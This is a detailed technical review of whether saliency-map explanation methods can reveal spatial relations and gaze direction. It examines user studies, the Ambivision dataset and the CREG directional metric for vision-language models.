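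Tomaszewska and Biecek judged the saliency maps vague and hard to interpret. In a KITTI photograph whose nearest vehicle was 8 to 20 metres away, LIME highlighted the vehicle, but nothing in the map indicated distance. They remark that a network that distinguishes cars from planes could have produced the same map.

These maps are illustrations from a handful of images. The paper does not score them or test whether readers could make sense of them. It also leaves out the comparison its remark suggests, which is to train a second network to recognise vehicles and see whether its maps look the same. KITTI is a slightly odd test of relations too, since the distance is between the vehicle and the camera, and the camera isn't in the picture. The network could be using the vehicle's apparent size or its height in the frame, and a highlighted vehicle is compatible with either.

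Tomaszewska and Biecek also describe a 2017 experiment in which a network output a relation between objects, such as "below", "behind" or "above". The researchers slid a cover across the image and mapped how the network's error changed. Tomaszewska and Biecek say that a reader could hardly tell which relation each map was meant to show without the captions.

### Whether maps help people predict a model

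If saliency maps show what a model relies on, studying them should help people predict the model's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with 1,150 online participants and six attribution methods. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. Most groups also saw a map for each image they studied, but one group never saw a map. A control group saw maps of eye-catching regions, made without using the model.

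There were three tasks. In the first, a model told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model sorted the leaves of two plant families that untrained people can't easily tell apart. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, two of the classes in the ImageNet photo collection. The *utility* of a method is roughly the accuracy of people who saw its maps divided by the accuracy of people who saw none:

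| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Saliency maps can help people predict a model's answers. By the last round of the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the model's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. No method helped people predict the model's answers for the foxes.

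Colin and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the failure correlated with how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Neither the complexity of the maps nor their faithfulness, measured by how far the output fell when the highlighted pixels were removed, accounted for it. A map that shows *where* mostly gives the answer if a model relies on snow, but highlighting the ears of both species helps little if the model relies on the exact shape of a fox's ear. This explanation is only plausible, because the correlation is over three tasks that also differ in other ways.

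None of the three tasks depended on a relation. If the explanation is right, relations should be even harder, since the highlighted regions would contain the same objects in both classes. But this kind of study could also make maps look better than they are. A participant who sees fifteen pictures of blocks along with the order model's answers might well notice the rule without any map, so accurate predictions would be weak evidence of what the map conveyed.

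Later studies leave the question open. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI that classified curves over time, so they knew which stretch of each curve decided the answer. They highlighted that stretch for some of their 200 participants and a partly wrong stretch for others. Participants predicted the AI's answers less accurately when only 70% or 55% of the highlighting was right. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted the answers well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The study used curves rather than photographs, but the finding is directly relevant to relations because it shows that people can know exactly where to look, and even predict correctly, without understanding what mattered there.

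Other recent studies gave participants easier tasks. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people chose the clearest and most accurate of four maps, which measures preference at least as much as understanding. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at maps for photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. In *VisionLogic* (2025), Geng, Jiang and colleagues ran Colin and colleagues' test on 465 participants to compare concept-based explanations. Their method beat two older ones on huskies and wolves and on otters and beavers, but its lead on the two foxes was not significant. None of these studies tested whether a reader could tell that a model had relied on a relation.

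### What the viewer can see in the picture

One could object that people always view a saliency map together with the underlying picture. They can already see that the green block is on the left, so the map doesn't need to show it.

The picture shows that the relation holds, but not that the model's output depends on it, because many other relations hold in the same picture. Suppose the two blocks are also in the same row, equally large and less than three cells apart. A model might require both blocks plus any selection of the original relation and these three properties, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible models. They all output 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the masked versions, so they all have the same map.

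Readers will pick the relation that makes sense to them from among the sixteen. Rabold and colleagues give the example of a building that is a house because its three windows are next to each other, whereas a tower's are on top of each other. Many people shown a map with three highlighted windows and the label "house" would infer the relation "side by side". They might be right, but they would be relying on what they know about houses, and the model may have learned something else.

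Seeing the regions accurately can also be difficult. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies how a map's visual design affects people's judgement of whether the map lines up with an object. Its hypothesis is that design matters most when the alignment is ambiguous.

Maps are more useful for ruling a relation out. If hiding the bottle makes no difference to the output, the model did not need the cup to be left of that bottle in this picture, unless it used a second bottle once the first was hidden. The inference can also fail if the model has a rule that forbids an arrangement, such as "no bottle to the left of the cup". Hiding a bottle on the right then changes nothing, although moving it to the left would change the output. Rabold and colleagues' point about absence also applies here, to an absent relation.

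### Signed and contrastive maps

A *signed* map separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, often in two colours. If the order model gave −1 to blocks in the wrong order, the two blocks in a picture with blue on the left would each get a Shapley value of −½. The reader would learn that both blocks count against the class here, but would still have to guess whether the reason is their order, their colours or the gap between them.

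A *contrastive* map is meant to show why a model chose one class rather than another, which is a narrower question than why it chose that class at all. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that people looking at a map often have a comparison in mind and that the map should fit it. The paper distinguishes questions about one class alone ("Why husky?") from questions that contrast two ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). Both kinds can also be about groups of classes, as in "Why dog?" or "Why car and not truck?"

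A simple way to make a contrastive map is to apply an attribution method to the difference between two class scores. This removes evidence that supports both classes equally. For Rabold and colleagues' building, a map for "house and not tower" should leave out the brickwork and keep the windows, which brings the reader closer to the relation.

A contrastive map still can't show the relation. Let class A be "green left of blue" and class B "blue left of green". With green on the left, the scores for the masked versions are 0, 0, 0, 1 for A and 0, 0, 0, 0 for B. The difference is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the contrastive map is the same as the map for A alone, ½ for green and ½ for blue, even though it now explains A's score relative to B's. A reader who knows that the alternative was "blue left of green" can guess that order matters, but only from the names of the classes.

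Elisha and colleagues also propose four measures of how well a map answers its question. For "Why a sports car and not a convertible?", they black out the top 10% of pixels in the map, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they compute

P(convertible) − P(sports car)

and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A good map makes the probability of "convertible" overtake that of "sports car" early. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 network, a method called Iterated Integrated Attributions scored 25.1, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM 22.6 and Integrated Gradients 13.5. The measure does distinguish between maps that answer the question well and badly. But all four measures work by masking, so the two-block argument applies to them as it does to the maps. The presence model and the order model would produce the same curve, and a map could get a perfect score without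 revealing which of them it came from.

*CASE* (2025) makes contrastive maps by removing the parts of the gradient that a class shares with classes the model often confuses it with. It also introduces a test that measures how much the top pixels for different classes overlap in one image. Heavy overlap is a bad sign if the classes should depend on different parts of the image. But "green left of blue" and "blue left of green" both depend on the same two blocks, so maps that overlap heavily may be accurate.

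### Maps before and after an edit

The reply with the most to it is that people can compare maps. Swap the two blocks, make a second map, and the models come apart:

| | Output before | Scores before (green, blue) | Output after | Scores after (green, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence model | 1 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ |
| Order model | 1 | ½, ½ | 0 | 0, 0 |

This works, but the outputs alone already distinguish the models. Shapley values add up to the output for the picture minus the output with everything hidden, so when the output for the picture drops from 1 to 0, their sum drops too.

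*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) relates masking to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. The same reasoning applies to swapping, but a comparison shows only the effect of what it varies, which is a part's presence in masking and its position in swapping. Here the information about order comes from the edit, and the maps show it.

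The second map can still be worth making. Suppose the picture also has a red border, and the model outputs 1 if green is left of blue or if there is a red border. Swapping the blocks leaves the output at 1 because the border is enough, so someone who looked only at the outputs would conclude that order doesn't matter. But the Shapley values change from 1/6 for each block and 2/3 for the border to 0 for each block and 1 for the border. The maps differ because making them involves hiding the border. Swapping the blocks with the border covered would show the effect of order directly, but someone would have to think of covering the border.

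A saliency map of the edited picture can also reveal a bad edit. If the map highlights the seam around a bottle that someone has moved, the seam may have changed the output, and the test needs a cleaner edit.

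## Gaze direction in ambiguous animal images

Newen and colleagues built a dataset called Ambivision to test explanation methods on pictures like the duck-rabbit. They conclude that common methods fail to show which way an animal looks, and that classifiers improve when given this information. The classifiers did improve, but the experiment gives little reason to think that direction caused the improvement, or that the explanation methods left out anything the classifiers had used.

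### The pictures and their labels

Ambivision contains over 200 pictures, each with one animal hidden in the body of another. The researchers made them with ChatGPT, using about 150 prompts for each usable picture, or roughly 30,000 in total. In one prompt, they requested a blend of a tiger and a falcon that would look like a crouching tiger from one angle and a swooping falcon from another. Only 41 pictures are in colour, because convincing colour illusions were harder to produce.

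The labels for both animals in a picture give each one's class, a box around its body, the position of its eye (e) and the direction of its head (d). If two eyes are visible, e is the position of the right eye. The gaze formula is g = e + αd, so "gaze" here means head direction. Head direction is an unreliable proxy for gaze in people but a safer one in birds. *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* (2025) describes head orientation as a reliable proxy for a bird's gaze, provided that experiments have established where its visual field lies.

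In the dataset version with drawn arrows, an animal that looks straight out of the picture can have at most a dot, because its gaze direction d is (0, 0). This was a particular problem with owls, which ChatGPT kept drawing face-on until the researchers asked for flying ones.

The researchers kept only pictures in which the two animals differ in eye position, gaze direction, or both. In most of these pictures the directions differ, but a lion and an eagle, for example, can look the same way and differ only in eye position. The researchers put pictures with two visible animals but neither difference in a separate folder. These pictures show that an image can be ambiguous without any difference in gaze. Because the dataset excludes them, it can't show how often ambiguity depends on such a difference.

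They also varied the direction within each class, so that a classifier could not learn, say, that penguins always look left. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that direction alone carries almost no information about the class. If penguins and horses each face left half the time, then

P(penguin | faces left) = P(penguin)

and learning that the animal faces left doesn't help to identify it. Direction can still help in combination with the rest of the picture, for example by showing which end of the body is the front.

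### What the explanation methods returned

In a picture that merges a rabbit and a bear, Integrated Gradients produced very similar maps for the two classes. The map for "bear" clearly marked the rabbit's head, and both maps marked the bear's face. Grad-CAM also separated the animals poorly where their bodies overlap.

ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar ones into candidate concepts, did no better on the bird class. Of the three concepts Newen and colleagues show, one contained nothing useful, one picked out wing dots, which many birds don't have, and one may have been wings but also included something meaningless at the bottom of the image. ACE found neither eyes nor gaze direction.

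PIP-Net works differently, because it doesn't explain another network. It is a classifier that comes with its own explanations, which consist of *prototypes*: learned patterns, such as a type of feather or fur, that it looks for in the picture. A convolutional network first gives each patch of the image a list of numbers, one per prototype. A softmax then turns the list into shares that add up to 1, which, as *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes, pushes each patch towards a single prototype. Write pₖ(h, w) for the share of prototype k in the patch at row h and column w. For each prototype, PIP-Net keeps only the best match anywhere in the picture:

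sₖ = the largest value of pₖ(h, w) over all patches

The score of class c is then a weighted sum,

score of c = w꜀₁s₁ + w꜀₂s₂ + … + w꜀ₖsₖ

in which no weight is negative, so a prototype can count for a class but never against it. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which applies PIP-Net to chest X-rays, uses 768 prototypes. To explain the answer "eagle", PIP-Net marks the patches where the prototypes that contributed most to "eagle" had their best match.

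PIP-Net keeps only the score of each prototype's best match and discards the match's position. If a cup and a bottle swap places and their patches match the same prototypes as well as before, every sₖ and the output stay the same. PIP-Net can then detect "left of" only if the numbers for a single patch already reflect both objects, which is possible because a convolutional network also takes in some of each patch's surroundings. Direction is easier for PIP-Net to detect, since one prototype could respond to beaks that point left and another to beaks that point right. A reader who saw a row of example patches with left-pointing beaks might notice what they have in common.

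Newen and colleagues found instead that, in a picture merging an eagle and a cheetah, PIP-Net marked both the eagle's feathers and the cheetah's fur as evidence for "eagle". One prototype even included tiger eyes. Muddled prototypes also occur outside optical illusions. *Personalized Interpretability* reports that PIP-Net users often encounter prototypes without a clear meaning.

### Bad explanations or bad classifiers?

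PIP-Net's formula suggests how the cheetah came to count as evidence for an eagle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prototype for speckled surfaces matches the feathers at 0.8 and the fur at 0.9, and that its weight for "eagle" is 2. PIP-Net keeps the higher match, 0.9, adds 1.8 to the score for "eagle" and draws its box on the cheetah. The box would accurately show that the classifier used cheetah fur as evidence for an eagle, and a better explanation method would have shown the same thing. Newen and colleagues, however, treat such a box as a failure of the explanation.

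The bear map that marks a rabbit's head may be accurate in the same way. Newen and colleagues note that the model struggles to distinguish the two animals. They could have tested whether the map or the model was wrong by hiding the rabbit's head and checking whether the score for "bear" fell, but they report no such test.

They also present one or a few pictures per method, without a score, so a reader can't tell how often the maps for two animals nearly coincide or whether the examples are typical. "Very similar" is weaker than the claim they make about the duck-rabbit, that the maps for the two classes could be exactly the same.

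Leaving out gaze direction is a fault only if the classifier used gaze. Newen and colleagues did not test this by turning the animals' heads in the images. There is some reason to doubt that the classifier used gaze, since developers usually train ImageNet classifiers on randomly mirrored photographs.

### Training with arrows and eye marks

To show that gaze is worth including, Newen and colleagues took five classifiers already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on Ambivision. The classifiers were ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-13, VGG-16 and a larger ResNet, which the paper calls "Resnet52" but the plots label ResNet50. There were four versions of the pictures:

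- with an arrow for the gaze direction
- with a mark at the eye
- with marks at random places
- with no marks

The researchers tried three learning rates and trained for up to 1,000 passes through the data. In the main results, an answer counted as correct if it named either of the two animals.

Arrows and eye marks both led to higher accuracy than random marks or no marks, and Newen and colleagues report gains of over 20%. The results were the same when only one animal counted as correct. The eye mark worked best, and a mark close to the eye was enough.

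The size of the gain is hard to judge because the researchers don't specify whether 20% means percentage points, and they report neither a statistical test nor how many pictures they held back for testing. If they tested on a fifth of 200 pictures, a gain of 20 points would be eight more correct answers out of 40. The improvement appeared with every classifier and learning rate, so it is probably not an accident of one training run, but all the runs may have shared the same small set of test pictures. The accuracy plots in the lead author's dissertation, *Uncertainty Quantification for Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning* (Newen, 2025), have axes labelled up to 60%, so even the best classifiers probably got many pictures wrong.

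Newen and colleagues also say that the arrows were part of the training set, but not whether the test pictures had them. If the test pictures had arrows, the classifiers received a hint from a human annotator that ordinary pictures don't contain. If not, the result is more interesting, because the classifiers would have learned something from the arrows that carried over to unmarked pictures.

### Did direction help, or only the position of the head?

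The eye mark, which shows only a place, did better than the arrow, which starts at the eye and shows both a place and a direction. If direction had been useful in addition to place, the arrow should have done better. The arrow may have done worse for another reason, such as covering more of the animal, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that direction was the helpful part. The random marks rule out the possibility that any mark helps wherever it is, but they leave both the arrow's place and its direction as possible explanations.

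Another result fits this reading. Newen and colleagues first tried to supply the gaze as numbers, by appending e and d to the network's output just before the final softmax and training a small additional network on the result. They detected no increase in accuracy, although those four numbers contain everything that the arrow shows. The difference is probably due to timing. An arrow drawn in the picture is there from the first layer, but by the final step the network has reduced the picture to a short list of numbers, and coordinates can no longer direct it to the head. This is a guess, and small networks trained on a couple of hundred pictures can fail for many other reasons. Still, if direction alone were a strong clue to the class, the numbers should have helped even at the last step.

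The red circle on the duck-rabbit also changed a model's answer without showing a direction. When Takatsuki and colleagues moved the circle across the drawing, LLaVA-1.5-7B's preference for "bird" or "rabbit" broadly followed the balance between image positions that read as "bird" inside the model and positions that read as "rabbit". The same happened when they rotated the drawing by a few degrees. This is a correlation in a single VLM, but it suggests that a mark can change a model's answer by changing the evidence from local parts, such as a beak or a mouth. A circle at the eye of an Ambivision animal might do the same.

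Testing pictures in which the arrow starts at the correct eye but points in a random direction would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy stayed as high as with the true arrows, the arrow's direction would have contributed nothing. If accuracy fell to the level of the unmarked pictures, the arrow's position alone would not explain the gain.

The results of that test would apply only to classifiers that receive marks. A classifier may benefit from an arrow even if it didn't use gaze before the arrow was added. The training experiment therefore can't show that Grad-CAM or ACE missed something in an ordinary classifier.

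An explanation that mentions gaze might be easier for people to understand, since people who see the duck also see it facing left. RC Trust (2026), the research centre behind the study, presents better interpretability as one of the study's findings. But the study had no participants, so the claim rests on a few example maps. Newen's own dissertation criticises researchers for often calling a method interpretable without testing it properly on people. Explanations that suit the viewer can also mislead, because a clear and convincing description of why a person sees a duck can still be wrong about the model.

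There has been no new evidence since. The paper has had only one version, from May 2025. Newen includes it, lightly revised, as a chapter with the same experiments, and leaves automatic detection of viewing direction to future work.

### When the direction is in the pixels

Newen and colleagues also used LIME to compare two classifiers, one trained with arrows and one without, on a picture of a badger and a pigeon. For the classifier trained without arrows, LIME highlighted areas that the two animals share and left out the eyes. For the one trained with arrows, it highlighted fewer shared areas, more of the region around the pigeon's eyes, and the arrow itself. Grad-CAM showed a similar improvement on a fox and a bear, highlighting less of the bear for "fox" and less of the fox for "bear". In the PIP-Net classifier trained with arrows, one of the important patches for "bird" contained either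 the beak or the eye with its arrow.

A saliency map can mark a direction once someone has drawn it in the image, here as an arrow. LIME can then hide the arrow and leave the head visible, whereas the original image had no region that LIME could hide to remove the direction without removing the head. If the map highlights the arrow, a reader can read the direction from it.

Even then, the map does not show that the direction mattered. Masking can't reverse an arrow, so a classifier that uses the arrow only to find the head could produce the same map as one that uses its direction. LIME also scores whole superpixels, and a superpixel that contains the start of the arrow may also contain the eye. Given how well the eye mark did, the eye could account for part of that superpixel's score.

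### A test with a known answer

Ambivision can't settle whether explanation methods miss gaze direction, because nobody knows whether its classifiers use it. Testing the methods on a classifier that has to use gaze direction would avoid this problem. One could render pictures of a dog or a fox, on grass or snow, with the head in the left or right half of the frame, facing left or right, with all 16 combinations equally common. One could then train four networks of the same design on these pictures, one to classify the animal, one the background, one the position of the head and one the direction it faces.

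The 16 combinations are equally common, so the other three properties don't help predict direction. A network that predicts direction accurately must be using the direction itself or something that changes with it, such as which side of the head the muzzle is on. Random mirroring has to stay off during training, or the network could not learn the task. Before explaining the network, researchers should check that its output changes when the head turns and stays the same when only the animal, the background or the position changes.

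Readers would then see one picture with one explanation, without the network's answer, and choose which of the four properties the network relies on. Guessing gives 25%. But the overall score could mislead. Take a map that shows perfectly *where* the evidence is and nothing else, and suppose that the networks for animal, position and direction all rely on the head:

| The network relies on | The map highlights | Correct answers to expect |
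|---|---|---|
| Background | background | 100% |
| Animal | head | 33% |
| Position of the head | head | 33% |
| Direction of the head | head | 33% |

The average is 50%, twice the chance level, although the readers have learned nothing about direction. The average over the three networks that rely on the head is more informative because it stays at 33% both for readers who guess and for readers who answer "direction" whenever the head is highlighted. If 300 people each judged one explanation from these three networks, guessing would produce about 100 correct answers, and it would produce 117 or more only about 2% of the time. A method could still beat guessing overall by showing only the animal or the position, so it is also necessary to check whether readers choose "direction" more often for the direction network than for the other two.

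Readers might do better with real maps than the table suggests. The direction network's maps could highlight the muzzle while the animal network's maps highlight the ears, and readers could learn this difference from examples. They could then tell which network produced a map even if the map didn't show them a direction. Testing new readers, without practice examples, on networks trained from a different random start would make it harder to recognise the network this way.

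Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and ACE could explain the same four networks. PIP-Net would have to learn the four tasks itself, because it can explain only its own decisions. If a method conveyed direction in this test but showed no gaze direction for a classifier trained on Ambivision, the most likely reason would be that the classifier doesn't use gaze.

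## Measuring direction in a saliency map

Asking people what they can read from a saliency map is slow and doesn't give a score for a single map. CREG (Compass Relational Evidence Graph), a 2026 framework, is an attempt to compute such a score for VLMs. The user asks a model where one object is relative to another, makes a saliency map for the answer, and measures whether the saliency lies in the direction of the target object from the reference object. For "the cup is left of the bottle", the highest saliency should be to the left of the bottle.

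CREG works with any attribution method that scores image patches, and it needs no training. It requires a box around each object, so it works only on labelled images.

The earlier version of CREG based its main experiments on one gradient method and also tried the compass as a way to flag doubtful answers and re-rank them. The latest version drops those uses and presents CREG only as a measuring tool, and another attribution method now does better than the original gradient method.

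### From a map to a compass

CREG puts the origin at the centre of the reference object's box. Each patch i then has a distance rᵢ from the origin and an angle, where 0° is right and 90° is up. Eight sectors of 45° divide the circle, like the points of a compass. The share of sector k is

P(k) = (1/Z) × Σ sᵢ exp(−rᵢ² / 2σ²), summed over the patches i in sector k

where sᵢ is the saliency score of patch i and Z makes the eight shares add up to 1. The exponential term is a Gaussian weight that makes distant patches count for less. By default σ = 1.2d, where d is the distance between the centres of the two objects. A patch at the origin has a weight of 1, a patch as far away as the target has 0.71, and a patch twice as far away has 0.25.

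The direction of the map, θ_peak, is the middle of the sector with the largest share. The true direction comes from the boxes. If the reference object is at (x_A, y_A) and the target at (x_B, y_B), then

θ_true = atan2(−(y_B − y_A), x_B − x_A)

The function atan2 turns a vertical and a horizontal distance into an angle, and the minus sign is there because pixel rows count downwards from the top. The *Direction Alignment Error* is the angle between the two directions, measured the shorter way round:

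error = |((θ_peak − θ_true + 180°) mod 360°) − 180°|

The error is measured the shorter way around the circle, so directions of 350° and 10° differ by 20°. It ranges from 0° to 180°, and random scores give about 90°. A second measure, *Edge Accuracy*, is the share of images with an error of at most 45°. Random scores give about 25%.

Even a map with all its scores at the centre of the target will usually have an error above 0°, because the peak can only be at one of eight angles. This rounding can cause an error of up to 22.5°, and the average is about 11° if the true directions are evenly spread.

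### How a distractor flips the result

Suppose the target is 100 pixels to the right of the reference object, so d = 100, σ = 120 and the true direction is 0°. The sectors are centred on 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. The map gives the target a score of 0.5. It also gives some score to a distractor, a lamp 50 pixels from the reference object at 135° (up and to the left). The rest of the map is empty.

| | Target | Distractor, score 0.3 | Distractor, score 0.4 |
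|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for distance | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Score × weight | 0.353 | 0.275 | 0.367 |

With a distractor score of 0.3, the target's sector is the largest, the peak points right and the error is 0°. With a score of 0.4, the peak jumps to the lamp and the error is 135°. The target still has the highest score in the map, but the lamp is closer, so it gets more weight. The peak switches at a distractor score of about 0.385.

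A small change in a map can therefore turn a perfect result into a very bad one, although this matters less when results are averaged over hundreds of images. The developers also tried a circular mean, which averages the eight directions in proportion to their shares. In the example, it would give an error of 51° before the change and 70° after it. On 200 real images, the average error was 49.5° with the circular mean and 56.0° with the peak, and the ranking of the attribution methods stayed the same. Varying σ over a wide range typically changed the error by less than 3°.

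The reference object can also act as a distractor. Its patches surround the origin, where the weights are close to 1. If its scores are evenly spread, they add about the same amount to every sector and don't shift the peak. If the map marks mainly the label on one side of a bottle, the label's scores can pull the peak towards that side. The label may still be useful to the model, which has to recognise the bottle before it can identify what is to its left.

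### How the attribution methods scored

The main experiments use Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM. For each question, the model received a photograph and answered with a number from 1 to 4 to indicate whether the target was left of, right of, above or below the reference object. The experiments used 300 photographs from COCO-Pairs, 296 from VG-Spatial and 240 from VSR. VSR has no boxes, so the developers matched its object names to the labelled objects in the COCO photo collection, which worked for only about a fifth of the suitable test examples.

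They compared six attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and RISE. *Attention rollout* multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much information from each patch reaches the last word of the prompt. *Transformer Attribution* does the same but first weights the attention by its gradient, so attention that doesn't affect the answer counts for less. The sixth method, *contrastive gradient × activation*, multiplies the activations in four late layers by their gradients.

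The developers also made three maps without the model, for comparison. The ranges cover the three sets of photographs:

| Map | Direction Alignment Error |
|---|---|
| Exact direction, taken from the box centres | 0° |
| Target's box filled evenly, everything else empty | 14.2° to 32.7° |
| Best attribution method on each set | 47.1° to 61.1° |
| Random scores | about 90° |

The best methods did much better than chance, so their maps carry some information about where the target is. But their errors were 28.4° to 34.4° larger than those of a map that fills in the target's box. Transformer Attribution did best overall and usually beat Grad-CAM. Its average error was 8.7° lower than that of the contrastive gradient method. Attention rollout and Integrated Gradients were weaker throughout.

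Other work partly supports that ranking. *AnswerMap* (2026), which presents a newer way to make maps for VLMs, cites a test of how faithful attribution methods are on image classifiers. Gradient-weighted attention again came top and Integrated Gradients scored low, but Grad-CAM also scored low, which fits the ranking less well. Grad-CAM's results in the CREG experiments have been unstable, since the earlier version gave it an error of 84.9°, close to chance, on 60 images from COCO-Pairs. The gap between real maps and the filled box is a safer result than the order of the methods.

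That gap arises at least partly because the filled box contains only the target, so it is bound to do well on a measure that rewards scores at the target. A faithful map of a model that compares two objects should mark the reference object too, and perhaps some of the background. The developers warn that the filled box is not a neutral baseline and isn't "doing reasoning". They conclude only that the real maps are more diffuse than the box, less organised by direction, or both.

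A harder problem is that the model may not have been using the relation at all. In the earlier version, its accuracy on COCO-Pairs was 41.3%, where guessing would give 25%. If a model gets most of the questions wrong, a map that points nowhere in particular could be an accurate picture of what it did. The earlier version also describes an experiment with two coloured squares placed at 16 different angles to each other. The compass peaked at the same places on the screen whatever the angle, with an error of 81.6°. The developers concluded that the model wasn't processing the relation in such artificial pictures, and switched to edited photographs. The same doubt applies to the photographs, though less strongly. It would have been better to run CREG only on images where swapping the objects changes the answer.

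### Asking about another relation

To find out what the compass was responding to, the developers made several maps of the same photograph, one explaining the model's score for "left", another for "right", and so on. If the maps conveyed the relation, they would presumably differ from one answer to the next. The peak matched the relation being explained 24.9% of the time, and chance is 25%.

The maps are probably constant rather than random. A peak that always points at the cup would agree with one of the four relations and disagree with the other three, which gives the same 25% agreement as chance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, supports this reading. It was only 0.004 between the compasses for opposite relations, so the maps for "left" and "right" would have been almost impossible to tell apart.

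A model that uses direction could still produce this result for two reasons. First, the developers point out that the gradients for the four answer numbers may be correlated, since much of what makes the model more likely to answer "1" may also make it more likely to answer "2". Second, when the cup is on the left, it is evidence both for "left" and against "right", so a faithful map without positive and negative signs might mark the cup for both answers. The result shows that these maps don't convey the relation to a reader, but leaves open whether the methods have misdescribed the model.

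Swapping the two objects in the question had a larger effect. Asking where the bottle is relative to the cup, instead of the reverse, moved the peak by 98.5° on average, with a spread of 52.7°. The developers take this as a sign that part of the map depends on the question. That may be true, but a full reversal would be 180°, and two unrelated peaks differ by 90° on average, with a similar spread. The swap changed the map but did little to turn the peak toward the opposite direction.

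### Moving the centre and splitting the variance

If a map is organised around the reference object, the compass should work best when centred on that object. But when the developers measured the same maps from other centres, the reference object had no advantage over random centres. In the earlier version, which used 100 random centres per image, the error on COCO-Pairs was 55.5° from the reference object, 53.6° from random centres and 48.4° from points in the background.

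This is weaker evidence than it looks. As the developers note, a map concentrated on the target will point at it from any starting point. Such a map would therefore not favour the true centre even if the model had compared the two objects.

When the centre was placed on the target itself, the error was exactly 22.5°, half the width of a sector, on both COCO-Pairs and VG-Spatial. The same error appeared for the coloured squares and for a second model. With the centre on the target, the distance to the target is zero and its direction is undefined, so 22.5° may be a by-product of the calculation. It is therefore not reliable evidence that the scores are concentrated on the target, which is how the earlier version interprets it.

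In a related test, moving the box centres by random amounts of about 50 pixels changed the error of the real maps by at most 3.7°, but raised the error of the exact direction by 24.2°. The developers count the small change as a strength, because CREG doesn't need precise boxes. But one would also expect a small change from diffuse maps, whose peaks only loosely match the objects' positions.

The developers also edited photographs to separate direction from location. In one set of edits, they moved the reference object and kept the target in place, which changed only the direction between them. They then calculated η², the proportion of the variation in the compass that a given change accounts for, which was 0.013 for direction and 0.069 for location. Location accounted for about five times as much variation as direction, but both effects were small, and most of the variation came from differences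 between photographs.

The earlier version made the opposite edit, leaving the reference object unchanged and pasting the target to its left, to its right, above it and below it. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the map's peak was within 45° of the target's new position 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the rate was 25%, no better than chance. Qwen2-VL's maps therefore follow the target to some extent, but they may also have followed traces of the edit, since blurred background had replaced the target at its old position.

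To test whether CREG could detect direction at all, its developers added an artificial directional signal to the maps as a positive control. CREG recovered the signal when it was strong enough. The null results are therefore evidently due to the real maps containing little directional signal, rather than to CREG being unable to detect it.

### What a low error would show

Even if a new attribution method had an error of 10° on all three sets, that would not show that its maps contain evidence of a relation. The filled box has nearly as low an error on one of the sets, and it contains no information about the model.

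Masking gives the presence model and the order model the same map, with ½ on the green block and ½ on the blue block to its right. If the compass is centred on the blue block and that block's ½ is spread evenly around it, the left sector gets 0.35 from the green block and 0.06 from the blue one, and each of the other sectors gets 0.06. The peak is on the left and the error is 0° for both models, though only the order model uses the order. No measure that uses only the map and the boxes could distinguish the two models.

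A high error is ambiguous as well. In the earlier version, the developers greyed out the sector at the peak of each map and recorded how much the model's score for the answer changed. On 60 images from COCO-Pairs the results were:

| Method | Direction Alignment Error | Average size of the change when its peak sector is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 76.0° | 0.798 |
| Contrastive gradient × activation | 55.5° | 0.474 |
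| Grad-CAM | 84.9° | 0.316 |

Attention rollout had a larger directional error than the contrastive method, but it found regions that mattered more to the output. A sector can matter a great deal without containing the target, for instance because it contains part of the reference object. Choosing a method by directional error alone would therefore have meant rejecting the map that better showed where the evidence was.

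Changing the relation is the more informative test because a map that only finds the target looks the same for "left" and "right", so it can't pass. If a method's maps differed reliably between the two, in a way that readers could interpret, that would be evidence that the method conveys a relation. Failing the test is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because of the problems with correlated gradients and wrong answers already discussed.

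A control question would make the directional error easier to interpret. One could ask the model "What colour is the cup?" about the same photograph, make a map for that answer, and measure its direction from the bottle as before. This question involves neither a relation nor the bottle, so if the error were as low as for "Where is the cup relative to the bottle?", the compass would be measuring how well the map finds the cup. Only the difference between the two errors could reflect the relation, and even that might just come from how strongly each map marks the bottle.

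### Better answers without better alignment

Improving a model's accuracy on spatial questions did not consistently make its saliency maps better aligned. The developers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B in three ways using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One version learned from the correct directions, one from the location of the target, and one from contrasts between relations. All three answered more accurately than before, but none had a consistently lower directional error on all the sets of photographs. Newer generations of models were also more accurate but had no lower error.

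This is less surprising if a map shows only where the evidence is. A model might find the cup and the bottle but choose randomly between "left" and "right". If it were then trained to compare their positions, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%. Its map and its directional error might stay the same, because it would still use the same two objects.

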